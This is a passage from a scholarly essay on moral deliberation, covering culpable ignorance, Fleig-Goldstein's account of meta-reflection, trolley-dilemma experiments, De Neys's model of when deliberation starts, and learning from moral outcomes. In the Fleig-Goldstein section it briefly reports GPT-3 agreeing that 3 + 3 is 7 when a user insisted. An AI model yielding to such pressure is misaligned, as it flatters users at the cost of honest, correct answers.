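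People may also take such judgements into account when they decide how much to think. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with economic games. In one, players could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them, and in the other, the researchers recorded how long players considered the cost. Players were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who did so seemed more trustworthy to observers, and they were in fact more trustworthy. However, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) retested one central result with 1,826 participants, against 735 in the original, and failed to replicate it. Across the 12 studies that failed to replicate in that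 project, the new effects averaged about 3% of the original size. The 2016 paper's other results were not retested, and it would be unwise to rely much on any of them.

Observers might prefer partners who don't calculate because, in theory, such partners are safer to rely on. Consider a colleague who checks each time how much of a burden helping would be, and helps only when the burden is small. If p is the chance that it is small, b the benefit of her help, and d the (negative) result of her letting someone down, relying on her is worth pb + (1 − p)d. If she helps nine times in ten, her help is worth 1 and her desertion −20, this comes to 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. On average, relying on her does more harm than good, even though she nearly always helps.

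But an act can earn trust without doing any good. In the formal model of *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people contribute to a joint project partly to show that they will return trust later. Contributing earns them trust if it predicts well enough that they will make the sacrifice that returning trust requires. This doesn't depend on the project's benefit, so contributing can earn trust even if the benefit is zero.

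The experiments therefore show what people praise and what they infer about character, but not whether the deliberation was right. A million dollars might buy equipment that saves several other children, in which case an administrator who refuses to consider the question avoids outrage but may let more patients die. Observers also disagree. Tetlock's libertarian students were barely annoyed by trades that outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists, but that difference in reaction can't make the same trades both acceptable and wrong.

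Praise can even make routing worse. An employee who refuses at once to drop the figure will probably look more principled than one who first finds out what the complaints were about, although only the second will learn whether customers are in danger. If an employee cares how she looks, she has a reason to decide quickly whenever her colleagues think the answer is obvious, which is also when a shared blind spot is most likely to go unnoticed.

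### Blame for what nobody noticed

People who miss a moral question are usually blamed for not thinking when they should have. Holly Smith, who later wrote about deciding how to decide, examined this kind of blame in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). Her main example is a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He means well, but he hasn't read a recent issue of his medical journal that explained the danger.

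Smith separates the doctor's failure to read the journal from the treatment that followed. She calls the first the benighting act, because he failed to improve his knowledge when he should have, and thetreatment is the unwitting wrong that resulted. He clearly deserves blame for not reading the journal. It is harder to say why he should also be blamed for the harm to the baby's eyesight, since he sincerely thought he was doing what was best. Another doctor may have skipped the same issue and never met such a baby, and if the first deserves more blame, the difference seems to be luck.

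A bad routing decision can have the same structure. If the employee stops thinking too soon, stopping is the benighting act and deleting the figure is the unwitting wrong. Her case differs from avoiding information on purpose, because she may not have known that she was ending her deliberation early.

Gideon Rosen turned this into a general argument in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). If someone does wrong out of ignorance, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for the ignorance. She is to blame for the ignorance only if she culpably neglected something she should have done to prevent it, such as asking or reflecting. But she may have neglected that out of ignorance too, and then she is to blame for the neglect only if she is to blame for the earlier ignorance. So she is to blame only if, at some point in this chain, she did something she knew at the time was wrong.

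We can apply Rosen's argument to the employee by tracing her mistake back through her career. She deleted the figure because she didn't realise that it mattered, and she didn't check because nobody in the office did, so checking had never seemed necessary. Suppose that in her first month a colleague offered to show her how readers use the reports, and she declined, knowing that she ought to accept. She would be to blame for declining, though that is a small wrong compared with a dangerous product. If there was no such moment, Rosen's argument implies that she is not to blame at all.

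Unlike the regress of deciding how to decide, this regress runs into the past, and it always ends somewhere because everyone's life has a beginning. But it may not end in an act the person knew was wrong. Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that it does, because people are good at persuading themselves that what they want to do is all right, and from outside this looks much like acting against one's better judgement. He accepts that the argument may excuse even an ancient slaveholder who had never heard anyone question slavery.

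Many philosophers think that failing to notice something can be blameworthy in itself, whether or not it can be traced to anything earlier. In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), Angela Smith describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. She didn't choose to forget, and she need not have done anything wrong earlier that led to it. But the friend can reasonably be hurt, because what people notice and remember reflects what they care about.

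George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) describes a case that is harder to explain this way. Alessandra leaves the family dog in her car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. A long, tangled dispute about their behaviour distracts her, and she forgets the dog until it has collapsed. She loves the dog, so her lapse is poor evidence that she doesn't care. Sher still holds her responsible, because the lapse falls below what we can expect of her and comes from the traits and habits of mind that make her who she is.

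Rosen can reply to both that nothing at the time prompted Alessandra to think of the dog, so it seems unfair to demand that she should have. This objection is strong in Alessandra's case but weaker for someone who consistently overlooks the same kind of thing. Suppose two employees both miss the importance of the complaints figure. One normally asks how a change will affect customers, but she has been up all night with a sick child. The other has never asked. Rosen's argument treats them alike unless one of them knowingly did something wrong in the past. Angela Smith's argument gives a reason to blame the second more, as the customers surely would.

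### Accountability as adjusting one's own reasoning

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, also sorts lapses by their causes. A driver who misses a change in the speed limit because another car is overtaking her dangerously and takes all her attention does wrong but isn't to blame. If she missed it because she was upset about work, she deserves a ticket. If she was drunk, and does the same thing twice more, she should lose her licence, because she has shown she isn't a competent driver. Fleig-Goldstein calls the underlying limitations excusable, forgivable and competence-undermining, respectively.

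Whether a lapse is excusable depends mainly on whether the agent can change the tendency behind it. Nobody can have a perfect memory, so forgetting is sometimes excusable. A driver can reasonably learn to keep her mind on the road when work is going badly, so failing to do so is forgivable but still earns blame. She can deserve a ticket without having knowingly done anything wrong, which conflicts with Rosen's conclusion. But this argument depends on whether she could reasonably have learned to stay focused. Rosen would ask how she could have, if she had no idea that her worries affected her driving.

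The sorting rests on a larger claim about what makes an agent accountable to norms. Fleig-Goldstein argues that it is a capacity called meta-reflection. An agent has this capacity, with respect to some goal, if she changes how she thinks when her limitations change, so that she continues to do as well as they allow. If she has it to a sufficient degree, she is committed to the norm and can answer for breaking it. Following a norm perfectly is neither sufficient for accountability, since a well-programmed machine might do it, nor necessary, since people break norms they are committed to. If Fleig-Goldstein is right, a form of routing is part of what makes someone a moral agent.

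Under this proposal, someone can test whether the employee is committed to honest reports by changing her circumstances and seeing what she does. If she is committed, she should start asking what the missing figures were when she has a quieter week. When a deadline is close, she should at least keep the complaints figures in and cut something safer to omit. If she gets an extra hour a day and still deletes whatever her manager points to, lack of time was not what stopped her.

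The test can also distinguish between two employees who behave identically when tired. One thinks it is wrong to leave out important figures but lets it happen at the end of a long day. The other thinks honesty doesn't apply to routine trimming. After a good night's sleep, the first includes the figures and the second still leaves them out. Fleig-Goldstein makes the same distinction between two vegans who would both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island, only one of whom thinks it wrong.

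Meta-reflection does not require a further layer of conscious thought, so the capacity for it avoids the regress, as Weatherson's dispositions do. A laptop that switches to a less demanding procedure when its battery runs low is a modest example, and Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a sufficiently resourceful toaster would be committed to making toast. But such a commitment can have any content. A swindler who adapts brilliantly to new obstacles is deeply committed to swindling. The employee's capacity to adjust her reasoning makes her answerable to a standard of honesty, but that standard must have another source.

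The same account applies to AI systems, and Fleig-Goldstein treats commitment as a matter of degree. The language model GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer, which Fleig-Goldstein counts as a limited commitment to rational norms. Some image generators, asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised when users complained, and drew another. A system that repeats an error no matter how often people point it out can't govern itself in that respect, so people have to watch it, and blaming it would be a mistake.

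It is harder to decide which failures to excuse in machines than in people, because machines' limitations are unlike ours. People know roughly how to judge a driver who fell asleep or texted at the wheel, but they have no settled attitude to a system that gives correct information 99% of the time and invents the rest. Nobody would accept that error rate in a pocket calculator, and Fleig-Goldstein thinks the right verdict on an AI system depends partly on what people use it for. Even for human drivers, the line between excusable and inexcusable failures may reflect social convention more than any deep moral fact. If so, whether the employee was to blame for not stopping to think depends partly on what her office and the people who rely on its reports have agreed to expect of her.

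## Experiments on how people notice that a moral dilemma needs thought

Whether it is fair to blame someone for not stopping to think depends partly on what could have made her stop. Psychologists have tried to find this out through experiments, mostly using dilemmas in which killing one person would save several.

### Greene's model under time pressure

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, but far more people approve of diverting the trolley than of pushing the stranger.

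Joshua Greene had earlier explained this difference with a dual-process model. In this model, the thought of pushing someone sets off a quick emotional reaction that supports a rule against killing, while slower, effortful reasoning compares the outcomes and supports saving the five. A person who approves of pushing the stranger has overridden that first reaction by deliberating. Psychologists usually call the two kinds of answer deontological (rule-based) and utilitarian (outcome-based).

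The model predicts fewer outcome-based answers when people have too little time or attention to deliberate. Researchers limit time with a deadline, and attention with cognitive load, a second task such as remembering digits. In a 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues, 82 people judged dilemmas, sometimes while watching for the number 5 in a moving stream of digits. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the second task slowed outcome-based answers by about 0.75 seconds but did not slow rule-based ones. The slowdown fits the model, but the task did not make outcome-based answers less common.

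A deadline did change people's answers in a study by Cummins and Cummins (2012), *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. They gave 189 students 20 dilemmas in scrolling text, so nobody could read ahead and gain extra time to decide. Some students could take as long as they liked to answer, while others had an average of 4.4 seconds, plus two more after a warning. Students with the deadline gave significantly fewer outcome-based answers to the hardest dilemmas, the ones that divided the students and took them longest. One of these asked whether to redirect a train away from five workers and towards one's own terminally ill child.

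So some outcome-based answers seem to need time, but the details don't fit Greene's explanation well. The deadline had more effect when the death was a side effect and involved no force, where outcome-based answers fell from 54% to 39%. If Greene were right, it should have mattered most when the agent had to kill someone deliberately and by force, because that is when people have a strong reaction to override. Students with unlimited time also answered the dilemmas about deliberate force more quickly, in 4.3 seconds against 6.2, although these should have caused the most conflict.

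Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found no overall effect. People who had to answer within 35 seconds gave outcome-based answers 48.6% of the time, against 45.3% for people who had to wait at least 35 seconds. People under cognitive load gave such answers 46.0% of the time, against 50.7% for a control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and only the second was in the direction Greene predicted. In the footbridge dilemma, where his model should work best, 25% of people under time pressure approved of pushing the stranger, compared with 15% of those who had to wait.

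The 35-second deadline in this study may have been too long to prevent deliberation. It presumably included reading the dilemma, but a fast reader would still have had time to think. The researchers did check that time pressure makes people rely more on intuition, but they used a jellybean puzzle with a seven-second limit, which is weak evidence about a 35-second limit. Still, the people who had to wait had plenty of time to deliberate, and it did not make them favour outcomes. If deliberation does push people towards outcome-based answers, the effect is probably small or limited to certain dilemmas.

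Response times are also poor evidence of deliberation. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay combined 26 experiments and found that the time people took did not reliably predict which kind of answer they gave. People tend to be slow when they give an answer that few others give to the same dilemma. Someone who takes a long time over the footbridge dilemma may therefore be finding it hard to choose, without having overridden an initial intuition.

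### What an answer reveals about the thinking behind it

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that tests of this kind assume much of what they are supposed to establish. Researchers count approval of the sacrifice as a sign of reasoning about outcomes, and refusal as a sign of following a rule. According to Quinlan and Cohen, this is valid only if people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes mistakes in applying it. If half the participants approve of diverting the trolley, perhaps half of them weighed the outcomes, but they may also all have answered at random, or all have weighed the outcomes and often made errors.

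The dilemmas may not separate the two kinds of reasoning. Quinlan and Cohen describe a study in which five professional philosophers examined a set adapted from Greene's. The philosophers judged that only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

Quinlan and Cohen also discuss an experiment in which participants could divert an electric shock from five mice to one. When the situation was hypothetical, 34% let the five mice be shocked, but only 16% did so when they stood in front of what seemed to be a working machine. The experimenters took this as evidence about when people reason about consequences. Quinlan and Cohen reply that the result shows only that people diverted the shock more often in the real situation. A single decision process could produce both results if the setting made people readier to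 act.

This criticism is strongest against inferring how a particular person reasoned from her answer. A comparison between groups can rely on weaker assumptions. Suppose people approve of a sacrifice 70% of the time when they deliberate and 40% of the time when they don't. If a deadline cuts the proportion who deliberate from 60% to 20%, approval falls from 58% to 46%. An experimenter could detect that fall without knowing how any individual reasoned, even though people sometimes approve and sometimes don't with either kind of thinking.

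A deadline might reduce outcome-based answers simply by making people more inclined to say no. Cummins and Cummins tested this with another 65 students, who answered each dilemma within six seconds and then again with no time limit. Half had to say whether it was appropriate to act, and the other half whether it was appropriate to refuse. In the hardest dilemmas, the extra time led to more outcome-based answers with both versions of the question, so a habit of saying no can't be the whole explanation.

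Another possibility is that pressure changes how much good an act must do before people will approve of it. *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* (Bialek and Terbeck, 2016) proposes that people compare the harm and the benefit at the same time, and that a strong emotional reaction to the harm makes them demand more benefit. In a pilot study for related work, only one of almost 200 people would kill a patient to save five others with his organs, while more than 60% would divert the trolley. Both acts save the same number of lives, so the numbers can't explain the difference in responses.

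For these reasons, an answer is poor evidence of how much thought went into it. An employee who refuses to delete the complaints figure may have thought carefully about her readers, or she may just dislike changing finished reports.

### The switching paradox

Even if Greene is right about which kind of thinking produces which answer, something has to start the deliberation. A common view is that people rely on intuition until deliberation finds a conflict with it. De Neys argues that this view is paradoxical. Suppose only deliberation can produce the thought that pushing the stranger is acceptable because it saves more lives. Someone who has not deliberated then has only one answer, so she cannot notice a conflict until she is already deliberating.

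One proposed solution is that people always deliberate a little, and deliberate more when they notice a problem. But a little deliberation can reveal a conflict with intuition only if it is enough to produce the conflicting answer, in which case that answer didn't need much deliberation. Other psychologists have proposed a third system that compares intuition with deliberation, but it couldn't compare them until deliberation had produced an answer.

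Intuition and deliberation could instead always run side by side. De Neys objects that this wastes effort on easy problems, and that intuition loses its speed if it has to wait for deliberation before answering. The last option is that people switch to deliberation only when something outside them makes them. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, but it can't explain why some people start to deliberate unprompted.

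Outside prompts do not create the same paradox. De Neys gives the example of hearing that a new colleague is called Sue and then learning that Sue is a man, which is surprising enough to make a person wonder whether she misheard. People also stop to think when a problem is so new that no answer comes to mind. The difficult case is when an answer comes to mind easily and nobody questions it.

### How competing intuitions could start deliberation

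De Neys concludes that intuition must be able to supply both answers. He thinks people develop many of their intuitions through practice. A child may work out 3 × 10 by adding three tens, while an adult simply knows it is 30. Similarly, an adult may feel the pull of saving five lives without calculating. He acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that practice turns deliberate answers into intuitive ones, although the general idea is well established.

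In his model, each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends on how firmly a person associates the answer with the situation. Uncertainty grows as the strengths of two competing intuitions become more equal:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold. Suppose the employee's threshold is 0.7. She has one intuition that she should trim the report as usual, and another that readers need the figure.

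| Her intuitions | "Trim it" | "Readers need it" | Uncertainty | Does she deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong habit, slight unease | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Strong habit, strong unease | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Strong habit only | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| Weak habit only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| No intuition | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Deliberation then changes how strong the intuitions are, and it stops when uncertainty falls back below the threshold. Suppose the employee in the second row opens the file and finds that customers have suffered burns. Her urge to trim the report drops to 0.2 and her concern for readers rises to 0.9. Uncertainty is now 0.3, so she stops deliberating and keeps the figure. Thinking can also increase uncertainty, for example if she looks for a good reason to trim the report and can't find one.

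This avoids the paradox because comparing the strengths is automatic. Like Pettit's guard, who can read until he hears the door, the employee doesn't have to decide whether to check for a conflict. The comparison isn't an ethical judgement either, since the same mechanism is supposed to work for puzzles about coloured marbles. Her moral education still matters, because it affects which intuitions she has and how strong they are.

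The rule for stopping is less reassuring, because an excuse can end deliberation as effectively as a discovery. De Neys notes that people often deliberate to justify what they already want to do. If the employee remembers a vague remark that the complaints data were provisional, her urge to trim might rise to 0.9 and her concern for readers fall to 0.4. Her uncertainty would then drop to 0.5 and she would stop, just as she did after finding out about the burns. Hare warned of this danger when he wrote that people "cook" their moral reasoning.

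The formula also leaves out the stakes. De Neys describes a customer called Steve who likes ice cream and cupcakes equally and has to choose one for dessert. His uncertainty is maximal, but he has almost nothing to gain from thinking about the choice. Judged by the value of computation, the employee's confident deletion could deserve far more thought than Steve's dessert.

De Neys says the formula is probably an oversimplification and suggests some changes. One is to multiply it by the strengths of both intuitions, so that a conflict between two strong intuitions produces more uncertainty than a conflict between two weak ones. Two intuitions of strength 0.9 would then give an uncertainty of 0.81, and two of 0.1 would give 0.01. But this version gives zero whenever there is only one intuition or none, so a person facing a completely new problem would never start to deliberate. It would need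 a separate rule for those cases.

### First answers and second answers

De Neys's model requires that people can reach outcome-based answers by intuition. Bence Bago and De Neys tested this in 2019 with a two-response method. Participants first answered as quickly as they could, under conditions meant to prevent deliberation, such as a tight deadline and a memory task. They then saw the dilemma again and could think for as long as they liked before giving a final answer.

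Quinlan and Cohen report that people's first and final answers were both outcome-based in about 74% of cases and both rule-based in 10%. In 11%, people changed from a rule-based answer to an outcome-based one, and in the remaining 5% or so they changed the other way. Of the cases that ended with an outcome-based answer, 87.5% had also started with one.

The 87.5% is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of all first answers were outcome-based. Even if people's second answers had nothing to do with their first, about 79% of the final outcome-based answers would have followed an outcome-based first answer. The 79% is the more important result, because Greene's original model implies that outcome-based answers should be rare when people can't deliberate. His model still gets some support from the people who changed their minds, since about half of the rule-based first answers changed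 after further thought, compared with only about 6% of the outcome-based ones.

Some participants may have deliberated a little before their first answer. De Neys replies that stricter deadlines and harder memory tasks usually don't change the results, but he accepts that no experiment can completely rule out such deliberation, because there is no agreed line between intuition and deliberation. Quinlan and Cohen's objection to the labels also applies here. A person who quickly approves of a sacrifice may not have been moved by the number of lives saved. De Neys considers that she may just enjoy the idea of killing, but thinks this is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

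Time to think made participants more likely to give a sound justification for an outcome-based answer, although most who gave that answer had already chosen it before deliberating. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that further thought corrected an error.

These experiments support the idea that people can reach either answer by intuition, but they do not show people deciding for themselves to think again, because the experimenter presented the dilemma a second time and invited them to reconsider. Work on conflict detection, which means registering that two intuitive responses disagree, comes closer to testing what prompts people to think further.

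In these studies, researchers compare a normal dilemma with a version that contains no conflict. For example, one version asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, and the other asks about killing five to save one. Both the rule against killing and the outcomes count against the second act. If people who refuse the first act have considered only the rule, they should find the two versions equally easy. De Neys reports that people generally take longer over the version with a conflict and feel less confident about it, even when they give the answer that intuition supposedly favours.

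Michał Białek and De Neys applied this approach to moral dilemmas. People who gave rule-based answers were also sensitive to the consequences, and Białek and Terbeck report that this was still true under cognitive load. The person who refuses to push the stranger therefore seems to register, without much effort, that refusing means more deaths. However, De Neys cites some studies of conflict detection that did not find such effects.

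People can register a conflict and still not act on it. In the first row of the table, the employee feels slightly uneasy and deletes the figure anyway. De Neys thinks people are conscious of this uncertainty but may not know its cause. Gioia may have felt something similar when he filed the report on the burned car. This kind of miss might be easier to prevent than one in which the person felt nothing, because the unease is a warning that people could learn to take more seriously.

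### A confident mistake raises no alarm

Psychologists who study metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, have a similar account of what starts deliberation. A first answer comes with a feeling of rightness, a sense of how likely it is to be correct. In two-response experiments, people can rate this feeling before they reconsider. In a commentary published with De Neys's article, Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi point out that people are more likely to go on to deliberate when they rate the feeling as weaker.

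Vega and colleagues (2021) studied the feeling of rightness in moral intuitions and how extreme people's moral judgements were. De Neys cites their work as further evidence that people who end with an outcome-based answer usually gave it from the start. He also thinks the feeling of rightness plays much the same role as uncertainty in his model. When only one intuition comes to mind, its strength determines how confident the person is, and a strong one gives her no reason to think further.

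But a strong intuition can be wrong. In De Neys's model, an intuition becomes strong when a person has practised it often, and she can practise a mistake as easily as a correct answer. Ackerman and Morsanyi add that the feeling of rightness depends on cues that can mislead, such as how believable a conclusion is. The employee has a strong habit of trimming reports, and if concern for readers never comes to mind, her uncertainty is only 0.1, however dangerous the product is.

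She can't solve this by becoming more cautious in general. To catch a mistake with an uncertainty of 0.1, she would have to lower her threshold below 0.1. Every harmless deletion she felt equally confident about would then also trigger deliberation, and she would be back to thinking about nearly everything. She needs a second intuition that appears when a deletion is dangerous but not when it is harmless.

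The experiments give little indication of how often the trigger fails in ethics, because the dilemmas have no agreed correct answers. Logical puzzles do have correct answers, and De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) in which people solved 62% of a range of such problems normally and 52% when the experimenters restricted their thinking. So most correct answers needed little deliberation, but 38% of answers were wrong even when people were free to think. The figures don't separate the errors of people who never stopped to deliberate from those of people who deliberated without success.

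Everyday moral problems may be harder to notice. Participants in a trolley experiment read that five people will die and must judge whether an act is right, but people rarely get such a prompt at work. Someone who reliably notices a conflict in the laboratory could therefore easily overlook one in a request like the manager's.

### Other triggers, and doubts about the two systems

Several commentators on De Neys's article think people may deliberate because of something other than a conflict between intuitions. Low, Butterfill and Michael suggest that people start deliberating when thinking feels difficult, which psychologists call low fluency. De Neys replies that we still have to explain why the thinking feels difficult. If the reason is that a second answer interferes with the first, his model already covers it.

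Others point out that the model barely covers external triggers, such as instructions or feedback. De Neys agrees that it should include them, and says he left them out because they raise no paradox. External triggers may matter more for reliability than the internal signal because they can reach someone who feels no doubt, as can the disagreement that Greene recommends heeding. In the model, a colleague's question might strengthen a competing intuition or lower the threshold for deliberation.

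Ackerman and Morsanyi also object that De Neys's rule for stopping could leave a person deliberating forever if her uncertainty never falls. In Ackerman's own model, people start out wanting a certain level of confidence and accept less as time passes. They also limit how long they will spend, and after that they may prefer to say they don't know or ask for help. Suppose the employee starts out wanting to be 80% confident and accepts ten percentage points less with each minute. If her confidence stays at 55%, she will stop after two and a half minutes. De Neys thinks this may be a good way to complete his model. Under Ackerman's model, though, people settle the hardest questions with the least confidence, unless they ask someone else.

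Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, accepts that intuition can generate both answers but distinguishes generating an answer from selecting it. Both answers might come to mind quickly even if one of them usually needs deliberation before a person chooses it. Dewey therefore recommends saying only that an answer is more likely to come from one kind of thinking, and checking such claims carefully. De Neys replies that he meant only that intuition can produce both answers, not that it always will. This weaker claim is compatible with the 11% who moved to an outcome-based answer after thinking.

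He similarly concedes that the trigger will sometimes fail to start deliberation when a person needs it, and sometimes start it when she doesn't. He claims that the model explains how people can switch successfully, but he doesn't say how often they do.

Some critics would stop dividing thinking into two systems because they see no good evidence that quick and slow thinking differ in kind. Some of them propose that people learn from past outcomes how much mental effort to use. De Neys agrees that the evidence doesn't establish a difference in kind, and that psychologists could study thinking without the two systems, but he finds the division useful for organising research. He also argues that dropping it would not remove the problem, because even if thinking varies only in degree, a person who has a plausible answer after a second's thought still needs something to make her continue.

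## Experiments on learning when to follow rules and when to weigh outcomes

If following a rule has often turned out badly, a person may, without deciding to, become more willing to look beyond it next time. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, tested this in four experiments with 2,328 participants.

They treat rule-following and cost-benefit reasoning as decision strategies, distinct from ethical theories. A utilitarian may choose to follow rules, for example, as Hare recommended. The cost-benefit reasoning in these experiments is fairly crude, based on how likely the most obvious outcomes are and how many people they affect.

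### Thirteen dilemmas with outcomes

Each participant worked through 13 dilemmas based on historical events. One takes place in 1987 on a sinking ferry, where a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking a rope ladder. If nobody pushes him off, many of the people behind him will probably drown. Cost-benefit reasoning favours pushing him, but the rule against killing forbids it. After each choice, participants read what happened before going on to the next dilemma.

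The outcome depended on a condition that the researchers assigned at random. In the first condition, pushing the man saves all the other passengers, and everyone dies if he is left there. In the second, he soon stumbles and falls off if left alone, and the others escape, but if he is pushed, he takes the ladder down with him and everyone drowns. The other dilemmas followed the same pattern, so cost-benefit reasoning always turned out well in the first condition and rule-following always did in the second.

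In Experiment 1 (387 participants), cost-benefit choices rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last in the group for which cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% in the group for which rule-following succeeded. Both shifts were modest. By the last dilemma, participants had seen twelve outcomes that all favoured their group's successful strategy, yet 32% of the first group and 44% of the second still chose the option that was bound to fail. Ratings of how right each act was changed less consistently than choices did.

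### Rewarding the strategy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person becomes more likely to repeat an act that turned out better than she expected. Maier and colleagues propose that the outcome also reinforces the strategy she used to choose the act, which they call metacognitive moral learning. Someone who pushes the man off the ladder and sees the others climb to safety would then become more willing to weigh outcomes in general, not just to push people off ladders. She might weigh outcomes in another of the dilemmas, about whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders.

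In one version of the model, each strategy has a value, which changes after the person uses it:

new value = old value + learning rate × (moral evaluation − old value)

The moral evaluation is her own rating of how things turned out, from −1 to 1. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, determines how much one outcome changes a strategy's value. Suppose both strategies start at 0 and her learning rate is 0.5. She pushes the man and rates the outcome 0.8, so the value of cost-benefit reasoning rises to 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In the next dilemma she weighs the outcomes again and rates the result 0.6, so the value rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.5. Rule-following stays at 0 because she hasn't used it. If her choices are moderately sensitive to the difference between the two values, her chance of using cost-benefit reasoning rises from 50% to 69% and then to 73%.

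In the other version, she learns how likely each strategy is to end well. Her estimate is:

(k + good outcomes) ÷ (2k + all outcomes)

Here k is the strength of her initial belief that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. If k is 2, the same two successes raise her estimate from 50% to 60% and then 67%. Psychologists call this model-based learning because she builds a model of what her choices lead to. They call the first version model-free.

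The probability model ignores how good or bad an outcome is, which matters when disasters are rare. Suppose a strategy produces nine slight successes, each rated 0.1, and then a catastrophe rated −1. Under the probability model, the estimated chance of a good outcome is still 79%. In the value model, the catastrophe lowers the strategy's value to −0.45, but three more slight successes bring it back above zero. A person who learned in either way could soon return to a strategy that occasionally kills someone.

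### Learning about strategies or about acts

The researchers asked about the cost-benefit option in eight dilemmas and the rule-following option in the other five, so that they could tell participants who had learned to weigh outcomes from those who had learned that saying yes works. In one of the five, a vet who develops vaccines through animal experiments must decide whether to quit. When cost-benefit reasoning succeeds, someone learning about strategies should push the man off the ladder and stay in the job, while someone learning about acts should say yes to both pushing and quitting.

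The researchers fitted models of both kinds, and models with no learning, to each participant's choices in Experiments 2 to 4. The table gives the estimated percentage of participants whom each kind of model described best.

| Experiment | Strategy that succeeded | Learned about strategies | Learned about acts | Did not learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cost-benefit reasoning | 89.4% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
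| 2 | Rule-following | 27.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 | Cost-benefit reasoning | 92.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | Rule-following | 35.8% | 60.8% | 3.4% |
| 4 | Cost-benefit reasoning | 85.5% | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| 4 | Rule-following | 41.9% | 53.5% | 4.6% |

Most people seem to have learned about strategies when cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, but only a minority did when rules succeeded. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because there is one cost-benefit strategy but many rules. Somebody who learns from the ferry dilemma that it is best not to kill gets little help with a dilemma about fraud. They haven't tested this explanation. Doing so would require a series of dilemmas that all involve the same rule.

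The models of learning about acts are also crude, because they treat pushing a man and quitting a job as the same act of saying yes. They can't represent a person who learns to trust a particular rule, so the model comparison may have put some of these people in the wrong group. Still, if the explanation is right, an employee who once misled a customer with bad results may become more honest with customers without becoming more careful about reports.

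### Whether the lesson carries over

After the dilemmas in Experiment 1, participants filled in a questionnaire about whether it is acceptable to harm some people to help others. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed were about half a standard deviation more accepting of such harm. The differences in Experiments 2 and 3 were similar.

Experiment 2 also asked its 380 participants to divide £200 between two medical charities, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supports conventional research. Participants gave the first charity an average of £97.70 if cost-benefit reasoning had succeeded and £86.73 if following rules had. The difference was small and barely significant (p = 0.047 on a one-sided test).

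The same experiment looked for signs of the two kinds of learning. Participants' experience changed their estimates of how likely each option was to end well in new dilemmas, as the probability model predicts. Their experience made no detectable difference to how upset they felt when they imagined firing a fake gun at another actor. If they had come to feel that breaking rules was bad in itself, those who had seen rule-breaking end badly should have been more upset.

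Experiment 3 had 834 participants and three pairs of charities. Across all participants, the effect on donations was not significant (p = 0.061), but it was clear among those whose choices gave strong evidence of learning about strategies. Experiment 4 had 727 participants, who completed the dilemmas and then, about two hours later on average, a donation study that appeared to come from different researchers at another university. The strategy learners again differed in both attitudes and donations, so a wish to please the first experimenters can't easily explain the result.

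The comparison of strategy learners needs some caution because the researchers identified them from choices they made after random assignment. The learners were people who came to favour cost-benefit reasoning in one condition and rules in the other. Some may have leaned that way already, which would explain part of the difference in donations. The attitude results don't have this weakness because they include all participants. So there is good evidence that outcomes can change people's general attitudes for a short time, but weaker evidence that they change people's donations.

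### What feedback can and can't correct

On this account, feedback can end the regress. The choice of strategy can improve without a further check because the outcome automatically changes the strategy's value. A learned policy can also change when a person's circumstances do, unlike one fixed in advance.

But the feedback is the person's own moral evaluation of the outcome. The participants' evaluations were sensible enough, since people in a pilot study gave good ratings to outcomes in which most of the passengers survived. An employee who instead rates outcomes by whether her manager is pleased would learn just as efficiently to delete whatever he points to.

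*A computational theory of learning moral weights* simulates agents that learn whose welfare to consider through a similar process. They give a stakeholder's interests more weight when considering them led to better outcomes than expected. Agents in markets that rewarded cooperation with strangers learned to care about strangers, while agents in settings that rewarded exploitation did not. The simulations reproduce some real differences between societies, such as how often people returned lost letters in 188 Italian municipalities. This match doesn't prove that people learn this way, but the simulations show that learning from outcomes can make an agent morally worse if it is rewarded for the wrong things.

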